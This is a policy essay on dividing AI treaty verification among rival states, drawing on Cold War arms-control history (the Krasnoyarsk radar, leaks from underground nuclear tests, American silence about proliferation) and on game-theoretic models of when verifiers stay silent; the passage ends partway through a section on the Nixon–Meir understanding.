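# Splitting AI treaty verification among rivals: what happens when the rivals share an interest in cheating

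## How dividing verification among rivals is meant to work, and what it assumes

An AI treaty would be an agreement between states to limit how they, and the companies on their territory, develop or use powerful artificial intelligence. Verification means checking that the parties comply. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, list rules that such a treaty might contain. Some are mild, such as regular tests of the most capable ("frontier") models for risks to international security, or public disclosure of every frontier model and the computing power behind it. Stricter rules include limits on models specialised for military purposes, or a halt to developing a model while it poses risks that nobody can manage. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine another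 possible rule, a cap on the computation used to train a single model.

Rival states would want a way to verify each other's promises. A state that limits its AI development while its competitor does not weakens its own AI industry and still faces whatever dangers the competitor's systems create. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both gain from cooperating but each defects because neither can rely on the other. Reliable checks can make possible deals that would otherwise be unavailable. Their example is the end of the Cold War, when new methods of verifying missiles helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible. Scher and Thiergart argue against relying on goodwill because some governments may see a strategic benefit in cheating.

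### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues confine themselves to large-scale activity, by which they mean thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months. Within that range, whoever does the checking has four jobs. The checker must confirm that declared computing work really took place as declared, that the declared models, data and code obey the rules, that known data centres are not doing undeclared work on the side, and that nobody has a hidden cluster of chips somewhere else. A verification layer is a set of checks that covers all four jobs and so could show by itself whether a party is complying. Baker and colleagues describe six of them:

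- Security features inside the AI chips. Each chip would keep a signed record of its own work for confidential analysis. This gives the closest view of the computation, but the chips may come from suppliers whom the checker distrusts, and insecure ones might need replacing by the million.
- Network taps. Separate devices, which both sides have inspected, would sample the data passing between chips and compare it with what the owner declared.
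- Analogue sensors. Power meters and similar instruments would give an estimate of how much work the chips did. The checker would then re-run random pieces of the declared work on secure computers and see whether the totals add up.
- Whistleblower programmes. Employees would have regular private contact with the checker, along with protection and perhaps money for reporting a breach.
- Interviews with staff. Here the checker hopes for inconsistencies that employees let slip without intending to.
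- National intelligence. Spies, intercepted communications and hacking need no consent from the state under scrutiny, though other countries may find the results hard to confirm.

The first three layers are still mostly research projects, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until that research makes substantial progress. The other three could start sooner, with less certain results. Harack and colleagues similarly conclude that states cannot yet verify rules on what happens inside data centres, but could do so after about five years of serious effort.

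### Two kinds of independence

Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent" in a technical sense, meaning that one flaw should not defeat two layers. For example, a hidden backdoor in a chip might corrupt the chip's own record of its work, but a power meter outside the chip would still register electricity that the declared work cannot explain. The layers can also protect each other. Tampering with chips requires engineers to find a weakness and staff to exploit it, and any of them might reveal the tampering.

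The qualifier "largely" is fair. Chips that block forbidden work would help against hidden data centres only after someone had found the chip factories and perhaps the older clusters, probably with satellite images and human sources. A state could also weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews by confining its cheating to a few loyal, closely watched people.

Independence of interest means that no single motive would lead two layer-holders to stay silent. A layer-holder is the state, agency or company that operates a layer and sees its results first. Two layers can share no technical weakness and still lack this independence if both report to the same foreign ministry, which can withhold the results of both.

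Baker and colleagues say that they study methods of checking, and they leave almost entirely aside which organisations should carry them out. Their framework has a "Prover", who tries to demonstrate compliance, and a single "Verifier", who checks. It allows that chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users may all be working together, on a government's orders, to deceive the Verifier. But it contains no case in which verifiers collude, either with each other or with the Prover. This is a limit of scope and hardly an error, since the engineering problems are difficult even with an honest Verifier.

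The paper touches on the question only in passing. Baker and colleagues suggest that a cloud provider's or host government's failure to report a violation may be a sign of complicity (the host is whoever owns or governs the facilities under inspection). This treats silence as evidence against the inspected party, and assumes that the Verifier is not complicit and is willing to act. They also observe that an international body may be easier to trust with secrets than national verifiers, but would lack the intelligence capabilities of a major state.

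Baker and colleagues write that, in a hypothetical agreement that included the United States and China, a country with weak intelligence services might trust the Americans to verify and enforce Chinese compliance because doing so would serve American interests. It might trust the Chinese to verify and enforce American compliance for the same reason. This guess about rivals' motives is probably sound most of the time, but better sensors would not make it true.

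### Rivals as checkers: the Krasnoyarsk radar

Adversarial separation turns that guess into a design principle. The treaty gives different layers of verification to parties that distrust each other, rather than giving every layer to one Verifier, so that each party checks the others. Suppose that two rival states, A and B, sign a treaty with a ceiling on training runs. B builds and reads the network taps in A's data centres. An international agency interviews A's staff and runs the whistleblower office. B's spies continue to watch A. To hide a forbidden training run, A must deceive or buy off B and the agency separately, and B would presumably want to catch it. Under a single Verifier, one bribe or political favour could compromise all the layers at once, however good the engineering. The scheme's appeal is that ordinary hostility is supposed to motivate the checking, so no party needs to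 be public-spirited.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's missiles. It allowed large early-warning radars only on the edge of each country's territory and facing outward, because one deep inland might guide interceptors towards incoming warheads. Soviet planners wanted a radar to cover the approach from the north-east. In Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, retells the decision from the account of two former Soviet experts. A lawful site near Norilsk would have meant building in brutal weather with no infrastructure. The defence minister and the General Staff preferred a cheaper inland site near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, with the cover story that the radar was for tracking objects in space.

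An American spy satellite found the Krasnoyarsk radar site in July 1983, several years after construction began, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* explained that the radar strengthened the Reagan administration's argument that Soviet violations compelled the United States to press ahead with missile defences. The administration made the radar the centrepiece of a long public list of Soviet breaches. Prominent American supporters of arms control, including Robert McNamara and George Kennan, also criticised Moscow over it, which must have made the charge harder to dismiss as propaganda.

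The pressure went on for years. At a review of the treaty in Geneva in August 1988, the American delegation called the radar "a significant violation" and complained that the Soviet side would correct its breaches only if unacceptable demands were met (text in Federation of American Scientists, 1988). Washington also said that new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until the radar came down, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

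Soviet officials knew that the Americans were right. Vitaly Katayev wrote in an internal note in December 1986, since published by George Washington University, that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced into the country. In September 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wrote to President Bush, promising to dismantle the station without conditions. The next month his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station "constituted an open violation" of the treaty (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). Demolition had begun by May 1990 (Los Angeles Times, *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990).

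This is one of the clearest successes in the history of arms control for the idea that rivals will expose each other, but it only partly supports adversarial separation. One holder with one layer, its own intelligence service, did the decisive work, so the episode is evidence about motive but provides little evidence about the value of stacking layers. The process was also slow, with six years between the satellite's discovery and the public admission. And Moscow gave way under a leader who, in Krepon's judgement, wanted and needed a treaty on strategic weapons, to which the radar had become an obstacle. A government with less to gain might have kept claiming that the radar was for space tracking.

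### Detection, disclosure and the exposure condition

Even in this case, finding the radar and accusing Moscow were separate steps. A newspaper column described the radar in late July 1983. *Soviet SALT Cheating*, written afterwards by Manfred Hamm, a policy analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused the administration of "refusing to acknowledge the mounting evidence" and urged it to publicise what it knew. The administration eventually did so, but by Hamm's account it knew about the radar for a time and did not officially say so.

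Better instruments improve detection, but a layer-holder that learns of a violation must still decide whether to disclose it to the other parties or the public. A government may have respectable or disreputable reasons to stay silent. An accusation can reveal how its intelligence services got the evidence, spoil a negotiation on another subject, or provoke a counter-accusation about its own conduct. An accusation also creates pressure to punish the offender, and the penalties that Baker and colleagues list, from sanctions to cyber or military attacks, would hurt both sides.

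A violation comes to light only if at least one holder both detects it and gains more from disclosing it than from staying silent. This is the exposure condition. Suppose state B wants to embarrass state A, but its network taps have picked up nothing. The international agency has heard about the forbidden training run from an employee, but it depends on A for much of its budget and prefers to wait. The violation stays hidden because neither holder has both the evidence and a sufficient motive to disclose it.

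The condition can also fail without that kind of dependence. One way is tacit tolerance, in which parties leave each other's violations unexposed without ever agreeing to, because each understands that an accusation would invite one in return. Collusion goes further, because the parties coordinate their conduct at the expense of someone who relies on them to check each other. In an AI treaty, the most likely victim is a state or a public that relies on the treaty but holds no verification layer. Either outcome is possible even when the holders are generally hostile, since two governments can be rivals over almost everything and still both want to train a larger model than the treaty allows.

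In a hypothetical system with three layers that each detect 80% of violations and fail independently, all three miss a given violation with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%. If every holder reports what it finds, the system exposes 99.2% of violations.

Now add a 10% chance that all the holders prefer silence, whatever their instruments show. A violation comes out only if the holders are willing to speak (probability 0.9) and at least one layer has detected it (probability 0.992). The chance of exposure falls to 0.9 × 0.992 = 0.893, or 89.3%. In general, with *n* layers that each detect a share *d* of violations, and a probability *q* of common silence, the chance of exposure is

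(1 − *q*) × (1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ).

More layers push the second factor towards 1 and leave the first where it was.

| Number of layers | Exposure if all holders report | Exposure with a 10% chance of common silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 72.0% |
| 2 | 96.0% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% |
| 6 | 99.99% | 89.99% |

Adding more layers held by the same parties cannot raise exposure above 90%. With three layers, about 10.7 of every 100 violations stay hidden, and in 9.9 of those cases somebody has detected the violation and said nothing. Halving the chance that all parties stay silent, to 5%, perhaps by bringing in a party with different interests, would raise exposure to 94.2% with the original three layers.

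The fixed 10% is probably too low, because a state that plans to cheat does not choose its violation at random. Baker and colleagues make the equivalent point about technology, that a rational cheat attacks whichever of the checker's jobs is least likely to catch it. A cheat that also considers the other holders' motives will favour breaches that they are committing themselves or have their own reasons to overlook. The chance that they all stay silent about such breaches could be far higher than 10%. If it were 60%, the ceiling on detection would drop to 40%, even with all six layers working perfectly.

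## Nuclear test leaks after 1963: two rivals that kept quiet about each other's breaches

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963, banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left underground tests legal because the superpowers could not agree on how to verify a ban on them. Earthquakes and small explosions can look alike on a seismograph, so Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year, while Moscow would offer at most two or three. The final treaty covered the tests that the United States could detect by itself, as the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968) explained in an internal history. The treaty was therefore strong on detection, but disclosure was a problem.

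The 1963 treaty allowed underground tests unless they caused "radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the state responsible (Article I(1)(b), quoted in Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*). The rule sets no minimum amount, so on a literal reading any detectable trace abroad is a breach. However, *The Containment of Soviet Underground Nuclear Explosions* (Adushkin and Leith, 2001) points out that the Russian text uses a word closer to "fallout". Much of what escapes from an underground test is xenon and krypton, gases that drift away without settling on the ground, so a cloud of them over a neighbouring country could breach the English text but comply with the Russian one.

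Leaks from underground nuclear tests are hard to prevent entirely. The explosion fills a cavity with hot radioactive gas. Engineers plug the shaft or tunnel with rubble and concrete, but gas can still seep through cracked rock, escape along a geological fault or blow out the plug. Testers call a fast, large escape "venting".

### From a public statement to private complaints

On 15 January 1965 the Soviet Union set off an underground nuclear explosion at its Semipalatinsk site in Kazakhstan. Four days later the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (1965), which ran American nuclear testing, told the press that it had detected "a certain amount of venting". The commission added that the radioactivity measured so far would not expose anyone to a measurable dose, and that the State Department had asked Moscow for information. It mentioned the treaty but did not accuse anyone of breaking it. The test's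 designers would have expected a leak because, according to Adushkin and Leith, they were trying out nuclear explosions as a way to dig reservoirs, which meant throwing rock and soil into the air.

Within the week, on 22 January, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, delivered a protest from Moscow about Kiwi, an American reactor that engineers had deliberately run until it burned itself up. According to notes in *Arms Control and Disarmament*, a collection of diplomatic papers from the U.S. Department of State, Dobrynin said that the protest was unrelated to the American inquiry, then remarked that the two events might be similar "in that both may have been accidents". The Americans replied that a burning reactor was not a nuclear explosion, but he was not convinced. In April, three months after the public statement, he protested again, about an experiment in Plowshare, the American programme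 of peaceful nuclear explosions. By then each government had a grievance it could set against the other's.

The public heard little of this. In March 1966 the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, told Parliament that one Soviet test, in January 1965, had released a small amount of debris, and that a properly conducted test would not contaminate the atmosphere (Hansard 1966). Adushkin and Leith list two earlier Soviet releases, in September and October 1964, at the Arctic site of Novaya Zemlya. They estimate that the second released a million curies (one curie is the radioactivity of one gram of radium). Wilson may not have known about these releases, and it is unclear whether their debris crossed a border.

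The worst American leak after the treaty came on 18 December 1970. About three and a half minutes after a 10-kiloton test called Baneberry, a crack opened in the Nevada desert and radioactive gas and dust poured out. The Colorado Coalition's *One nuclear test that poisoned and killed* (2019), a campaign page, puts the release at 6.7 million curies over 24 hours and counts 86 test-site workers among those exposed. American officials traced the radioactivity to the Canadian border, and the leak received wide publicity in the United States.

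Canada then detected debris that it thought probably came from Baneberry. Keeny (1971), in *Memorandum From the Assistant Director of the Science and Technology Bureau*, told the head of the American arms control agency that the Canadians had raised the matter orally and "in low key", and had said they did not intend to protest formally or treat the leak as a violation. As a close ally, Canada had little wish to use its evidence. No foreign government except the Soviet one had officially approached Washington about American debris abroad before. Moscow also complained orally about Baneberry, but did not claim to have detected anything.

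By the mid-1970s the Americans were complaining regularly, in confidence. In a message about two Soviet explosions, they regretted the "relatively large amounts" of material and noted that leaks continued "year after year" (U.S. Department of State, *Telegram 57208 From the Department of State to the Embassies*, 1974). In their next complaint, they insisted that proper precautions could prevent such leaks (U.S. Department of State, *Telegram 12344 From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1975). When the Soviets answered that they were taking measures, the Americans replied that they expected the measures to succeed (U.S. Department of State, *Telegram 133038 From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1975).

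| American message | Soviet explosions newly named | Total so far | Soviet reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March 1974 | 2 | 17 | The authorities are taking the necessary measures |
| 16 January 1975 | 2 | 19 | The authorities are taking measures |
| 6 June 1975 | 0 | 19 | Nothing to add |
| 23 December 1975 | 3 | 22 | No violation; American tests leak too |

In December 1975, Washington told Moscow that the leaks were "inconsistent with the terms" of the treaty (U.S. Department of State, *Telegram 301860 From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1975). American diplomats had told the British embassy about the message beforehand, as they usually did. Moscow took almost four months to answer. In a note translated in *Telegram 92577 From the Department of State to the Embassy* (U.S. Department of State, 1976), it described the treaty as a ban on "fallout" and denied that radioactive particles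 had fallen outside Soviet territory. It added that Soviet monitors had found "radioactive products" outside the United States from two American tests early in 1976.

Each government let the other know that it had evidence, but both chose their words carefully and neither made the formal charge that might have forced a public reply. The Americans reminded their diplomats that "inconsistent" stopped short of directly alleging a violation. The Soviet note similarly referred to American "products", a term that does not appear in its account of what the treaty forbids.

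A State Department document describes a "gentleman's agreement against publicizing venting incidents" between Washington and Moscow. According to a summary by the National Security Archive, the research institute that published the document, the agreement was tacit and was meant to keep the leaks out of politics and avoid public criticism of nuclear testing in general, which worried Washington more than Moscow. Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 2. August 2013* (2013), a Danish peace chronology, reproduces the summary.

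This is a fairly pure case of tacit tolerance. Although the two governments kept objecting to the leaks in private, they did not disclose them to anyone else.

The restraint had ended by 1987. Moscow had stopped testing in August 1985 and spent 19 months urging Washington to do the same. When it resumed in February 1987, the first test leaked radioactive debris. The State Department publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty, according to The Press' *Soviet N-test attacked* (1987), a Reuters report. American officials would not reveal where they had found the debris or how much there was, because that would show how they had collected it. In May the Soviet foreign ministry publicly accused the United States of "regular and systematic" violations, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Tests Released Radioactive Isotopes, Soviets Say* reported.

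### How many tests leaked, and who paid for the silence

Nobody has published a full count of the leaks that crossed a border. Washington had complained to Moscow about 22 Soviet explosions by the end of 1975, and the declassified notes give no comparable count for American ones. Far more tests released radioactive material into the air. A Soviet record in Adushkin and Leith shows that about half of some 360 underground explosions at Semipalatinsk released gas, usually in small amounts. In about 4%, containment failed suddenly and under pressure. At Novaya Zemlya, 28 of 42 tests released more than faint traces, and five releases reached at least a million curies each.

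The same Soviet record lists only one Semipalatinsk test, the reservoir experiment of January 1965, as causing identifiable fallout abroad. The State Department's 1987 charge concerned another test at the same site. Both claims may be true if the Americans detected gas and the Soviet compilers counted only material that had settled. Either way, the number of breaches depends heavily on the word used to define one.

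The Office of Technology Assessment (1989), which advised Congress, found that 126 American tests since 1970 had released radioactive material into the atmosphere. After Baneberry the quantities were small, about 54,000 curies, and two-thirds of that came from one test, Mighty Oak, whose tunnel the operators deliberately purged. Earlier underground tests had released 25.3 million curies, though some of that predates the treaty. Comparisons between the two countries are rough because fresh debris decays quickly. According to *Monitoring Accidental Radiation Releases*, a chapter of the same report, a one-kiloton explosion in the open air leaves 41 billion curies after one minute and 10 million after twelve hours.

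The people closest to the tests faced the largest doses. Baneberry released 80,000 curies of iodine-131, according to Atomic Archive's *Baneberry*. This isotope settles on pasture, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid, so it is especially dangerous to infants. After an earlier test, Pin Stripe, leaked in April 1966, American officials took a Nevada dairy herd off pasture, and they later concluded there had been no health risk. Much less is known about the people living near the Soviet sites. Adushkin and Leith report dose rates above 500 roentgens an hour after a Novaya Zemlya test in 1987, high enough that about an hour of exposure could kill an unprotected person, but they do not say whether anyone was there.

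The silence also hurt the treaty's other members politically. There were eventually more than a hundred of them. Most non-nuclear states wanted a ban on all nuclear tests, and they could have made a stronger case for it with the list of 22 Soviet leaks and the Soviet list of American ones. The treaty they had joined promised to end radioactive contamination, but it gave them no part in verification and no right to see what the superpowers had found.

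### Why both governments could detect leaks and prefer silence

American instruments could detect small Soviet leaks. The test of 29 August 1974, one of those in the January 1975 complaint, released only 4,865 curies according to Adushkin and Leith's table, yet the Americans collected its debris outside the Soviet Union. They had spent 1964 and 1965 negotiating a secret agreement with Britain to extend their monitoring network to British and Commonwealth territory. Soviet monitoring services also claimed to have detected American leaks more than once.

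Neither government had much to gain from publishing such results. Both wanted to keep testing, and publicity about one side's leaks would strengthen the general case against underground tests. Strict compliance could also interrupt testing. After the Baneberry test, the Atomic Energy Commission suspended testing while it reviewed what had gone wrong, and its staff expected the halt to last until at least March 1971. Peaceful explosions gave the two governments another reason to avoid a public argument about the debris rule. The American arms control agency thought the treaty would need amending before anyone could carry out peaceful explosions that spread debris abroad. The Soviet Union eventually conducted 122 explosions under its peaceful programme.

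Each government suffered little direct harm from the other's leaks. The radiation doses abroad were usually tiny, and debris can be useful to a rival because its scientists may learn from it what kind of weapon was tested.

There is a reasonable defence of their behaviour. Most of the leaks were accidents that testers had tried to prevent. In Nevada, officials delayed about a third of tests because of the weather, partly to keep any leak from blowing towards Las Vegas. By the late 1980s American policy was to announce any release during or soon after a test. The treaty had also ended American and Soviet tests in the open air, which had spread far more radioactivity than the later leaks did. A public quarrel over traces of xenon might have endangered that gain, along with the mid-1970s negotiations on further limits. A private complaint lets the other government correct a fault without having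 to defend it in public.

Much of this is right, and on public health alone the treaty was probably worth more than publicity about its minor breaches. But the private channel achieved little. Soviet replies hardly changed between complaints, and Adushkin and Leith list another release of more than a million curies in October 1984, some twenty years after the first American inquiry. The clearest improvement followed Baneberry, which the American public knew about, though that is only one case and the size of the leak might have forced a review even without newspaper coverage. According to the National Security Archive, the governments were protecting nuclear testing from criticism as well as the treaty, and that motive is harder to reconcile with the defence.

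### Mutual silence as a repeated game

A simple model shows when such silence can last. Suppose that each period, each rival gains *g* from its own breach, for instance by keeping its test programme on schedule, and loses *h* from the other's breach. While both breach the rule and stay silent, each gets *g* − *h* per period. Either rival can expose the other and gain *x* once, such as from a propaganda victory. From the next period on, both comply and get zero.

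Exposure therefore brings *x* now at the price of all the future periods of silence. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a government gives to the next period compared with this one. It is low for a government that is impatient or expects the arrangement to end soon. The future periods are worth

δ(*g* − *h*) + δ²(*g* − *h*) + … = δ(*g* − *h*)/(1 − δ).

Silence holds if this is at least as large as *x*. When *g* is greater than *h*, the condition is the same as

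δ ≥ *x*/(*x* + *g* − *h*).

With *g* = 3, *h* = 1 and *x* = 5, the threshold is 5/7, or about 0.71. A government with δ = 0.9 values continued silence at 18, more than the 5 it would gain by speaking up, so it keeps quiet. If δ is 0.6, silence is worth only 3, and the government speaks up. The table varies *h*, the harm from the rival's breach, while holding *g* at 3 and *x* at 5.

| Harm from the rival's breach (*h*) | Net gain per period of silence | Silence holds if δ is at least |
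|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 3 or more | Zero or less | Never |

The test leaks fit the upper rows. Each government valued its own freedom to test, suffered little from the other's debris and expected to deal with the same rival for decades. Exposing a breach would have gained either side little and would probably have drawn an accusation in return. By 1987 the two were publicly blaming each other for continued testing, which probably made an accusation more valuable. In the model, if *x* rises from 5 to 20 while *g* stays at 3 and *h* at 1, the threshold rises from 0.71 to 0.91.

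The assumption that both sides comply after exposure is optimistic. Tests at Novaya Zemlya leaked again in September 1987 and May 1988, after the public accusations. If exposure changes nobody's conduct, the accuser loses nothing by speaking, and silence is harder to maintain than the formula implies. The model also assumes that the accuser gains something by speaking. If an accusation would hurt the accuser more than it helped, *x* is negative and silence can last even if *h* exceeds *g*. This may have been the case when the United States said little about the 1979 Vela flash, a suspected nuclear test by another state.

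When *x* is positive, silence fails as soon as *h* exceeds *g* for either rival, because one accuser is enough. Adversarial separation is therefore safest where each rival is hurt more by the other's cheating than it gains from its own. Harm to anyone else does not affect the threshold. It would have been the same if the leaks had been ten times worse for Nevada ranchers or Kazakh villagers but no worse for the two governments.

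An AI treaty would probably contain promises of both kinds. A secret military model could threaten the rival directly, so *h* would be large and the rival would have good reason to expose it. Skipping a required safety test is more like letting an underground nuclear test leak. Each government might gain several months of development time by skipping the safety test and lose little when its rival did the same, while much of the added risk fell on people in other countries.

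## American silence about other states' nuclear weapons programmes

Washington and Moscow each kept quiet about leaking nuclear tests to protect their own freedom to test. A government may also conceal a breach that it opposes and has no part in, because it expects publicity to damage the rules more than the breach has. The United States did this with several countries' secret nuclear weapons programmes. It was the strongest supporter of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, whose members, apart from five recognised nuclear powers, promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. It also usually knew more about secret programmes than other governments did.

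*The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson 2018) traces this silence to two fears. One is that publicising a violation makes violations look normal. Governments obey a rule partly because they believe that nearly everyone else does and that breaking it would disgrace them, so each exposed violation makes the next one less shameful. Researchers have found something similar among taxpayers, who underestimate how many others cheat when cheating is hard to see. The other fear is that a government that learns a hostile neighbour is building a bomb may decide that it needs one too. This fear matters less for human rights agreements, because one state's violation seldom endangers another.

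### Why a supporter of the rules might hide a breach

Carnegie and Carson model the argument as a game between three states. A may break the rules, E (the enforcer) can see whether A has done so, and B cannot see this but may follow A's example.

1. A decides whether to start a secret weapons programme. Only A and E know how badly A wants the weapons.
2. If A starts one, E learns how severely it could punish A.
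3. E publishes its evidence or hides it. Hiding carries a small cost, since the cover-up may come out later.
4. If E publishes, A either gives up the programme and escapes punishment, or carries on and suffers it.
5. B decides whether to seek weapons of its own. If E has stayed silent, B has to guess what A did.

E wants as many states as possible to comply. If exposing A's breach would make A stop, E exposes it, and B then has no reason to arm. E also exposes the breach if B's choice does not depend on A's, because hiding it would gain nothing. E hides the breach only if A would continue even after exposure and B would comply only while unaware of it.

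B's choice takes a little algebra. Let *w* be the value to B of each state that complies, including B itself, *b* the benefit of having the bomb, and *d* the extra security that a bomb gives B if A has one. If B knows that A has armed, complying is worth *w* and arming is worth *b* + *d*. If B knows that A is innocent, complying is worth 2*w* and arming *w* + *b*. B therefore copies A whenever *w* lies between *b* and *b* + *d*. If B is unsure, and puts the chance of a hidden programme at *r*, it complies as long as

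*r* < (*w* − *b*)/*d*.

With *w* = 5, *b* = 3 and *d* = 4, the threshold is 0.5. If B thinks there is a 30% chance that A is cheating, complying is worth 8.5 and arming 7.7, so B complies. Once E publishes proof that A is cheating, complying is worth 5 and arming 7, so B arms.

The algebra covers only the threat to neighbours. For simplicity, Carnegie and Carson assume that state B values its own compliance equally however many other states comply, so the algebra leaves out the fear that breaches will come to look normal. Support for that fear has to come from the historical documents.

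Concealment fails if B has complete information, because it works only while E's silence might also mean that A is innocent. If B knows how much A wants the bomb and how little E can do about it, B can work out that A has armed and that E is staying silent to keep B from reacting. For B, *r* is then 1, so it arms just as it would if E had published. A cover-up would burden E without any benefit, so E publishes.

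Silence also becomes less effective over time, as B picks up hints from other sources and *r* rises each time an old cover-up is exposed. Once *r* passes the threshold, B arms even when E says nothing, possibly in response to a programme that never existed.

An AI treaty could easily produce the same dilemma, because a forbidden training run is hard to reverse once the developer has copied the finished model. Suppose a government learns from its intelligence service that another member has trained such a model and will not give it up. The government may want the treaty to survive and have no violations of its own to hide, but still fear that announcing the discovery would make every other member race to catch up. In the repeated game used for the test leaks, *x*, the accuser's gain from speaking, is then negative.

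### Thirteen programmes

Carnegie and Carson tested the theory mainly on declassified American documents. They started from existing lists of countries that had sought nuclear weapons and selected the secret military programmes that were active after 1967 and that no test or announcement had openly confirmed. India qualifies until 1998 because it described its 1974 nuclear test as a peaceful explosion. They left out Iran because the case was still open, Yugoslavia because key American documents remain secret, and Syria because Washington had no special knowledge of its programme. That left 13 programmes in 12 countries, with Iraq's programmes before and after 1990 counted separately.

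For each programme, the study assessed whether American officials expected pressure to work and how many other states they expected to follow. It also treated the risk from publicity as high in the treaty's first decade, when the rule was fragile. A programme counts as publicised if Washington shared its intelligence with other governments, an international body or the press. It counts as concealed if Washington withheld the intelligence and tried to minimise attention at any time after the violation began.

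| Programmes | Did Washington expect pressure to work? | How many other states might follow? | Washington's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990 | No | Several | Concealed |
| Argentina, Brazil | No | One | Publicised |
| North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan, Iraq after 1990 | Yes | Several | Publicised |
| Libya | Yes | One | Publicised |
| Algeria | Yes | Probably none | Publicised |

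American leverage mattered in South Korea, which depended on the United States for loans, arms and protection. In 1975 American officials feared that a South Korean bomb would alarm Japan and lead the Soviet Union or China to give North Korea nuclear support. Washington warned possible suppliers in private, leaked the story to newspapers and threatened to cut military aid. Seoul suspended its weapons programme in December 1976.

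With India, American officials thought they had no such leverage. After the 1974 test they avoided criticising India publicly, although their intelligence analysts privately predicted that it would go on to build weapons in secret. The explosion was public, but Washington concealed its own judgement of what the explosion meant. According to a later intelligence review, the benefit of such ambiguity was that treaty members could "pretend nothing has happened" and avoid a divisive argument about repairing the rule.

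All 13 choices match the theory's prediction. This is good evidence that the two fears were real, but it is weaker than a perfect match would normally be, because the people who devised the theory also coded the choices, and the category "concealed" includes some programmes that Washington had publicised earlier. In 1977, for example, the United States openly took credit for stopping a South African nuclear test, after the Soviet Union had shared intelligence about the preparations. Argentina and Brazil are the only cases in which Washington publicised a programme that it did not expect to stop. They were neighbours with closely linked programmes, so they are nearly a single test of whether the fear of imitation made the difference.

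Carnegie and Carson argue that Washington's silence was not simply a way to shield its friends, since neither India nor Iraq was an ally, and South Korea, which was one, was still exposed. They concede that this explanation fits Pakistan better. American law required sanctions on countries that sought the bomb, so acknowledging Pakistan's programme would have cut off aid to a partner that Washington needed against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. The Reagan administration kept certifying that Pakistan had no nuclear device long after it knew otherwise.

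The two political scientists call this case "overdetermined", meaning that other motives could have produced the silence without any fear of imitation. They write that Washington had planned the concealment before the Soviet invasion of December 1979, but also that it did not try to hide the programme before 1980 and had shared intelligence with France to stop a sale of nuclear equipment. The claims about timing are hard to reconcile, and the case is probably best left out of the count.

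Iraq before 1990 is the nearest parallel to cheating inside an AI treaty. Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whereas Israel, India, Pakistan and South Africa had not joined it when Washington concealed their programmes, so those four were defying a general norm. American and British intelligence could follow Iraq's purchases through foreign companies, and by late 1989 an assessment for senior American officials described an aggressive search for nuclear weapons. Washington did not raise the matter with Baghdad or mention it in public. Officials doubted that pressure would work, worried that Syria and Iran would respond, and wanted more trade with Iraq. The treaty's other members learned the full extent of the programme from inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War.

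### The understanding between Nixon and Meir

Israel had promised not to be the first country to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 1968, while negotiating the sale of American Phantom jets, the Pentagon official Paul Warnke said that possessing a weapon would count as introducing it. The Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, replied that a weapon would count as introduced only after Israel had tested it and declared it publicly. On hearing this, Warnke concluded that Israel already had the bomb, according to *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006).

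Richard Nixon became president two months later. In April 1969 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, ordered a secret study of the options. In the order, he asked what to do if Washington knew that Israel had completed a nuclear device but the Arab states did not know. He excluded the government's arms control agency from the study. Officials declassified the order along with *Israel's Nuclear Program* (1969), a report by Under Secretary of State Richardson.

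Most of the officials involved wanted to press Israel to stop and to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, warned in July that failing to apply this pressure "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel" (documents published by Burr and Cohen, 2014). But Kissinger wrote in a memorandum of 19 July that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Burr and Cohen could not establish whether Nixon had seen this memorandum. However, the State Department's *The Rogers Plan*, a set of official document notes, records that Kissinger sent the president a memorandum for action and that Nixon approved guidance dated 19 July.

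Nixon would not threaten to withhold the Phantoms, so Richardson and Packard had little leverage when they questioned Rabin at the end of the month. On 26 September Nixon met the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, alone. No written record of what they agreed has surfaced in either country's archives, so historians have inferred it from later papers. Kissinger wrote in October that Nixon had asked Meir for "no visible introduction of nuclear weapons" and no test programme. Meir apparently agreed, and the White House stopped pressing, according to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006).

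In October Rabin gave Washington a formal definition of "introduction", which still avoided the word "possess". Kissinger recommended accepting an ambiguous assurance because it would put a "rationale for standing down" on the internal record. In February 1970 Rabin told him Israel did not intend to sign the treaty.

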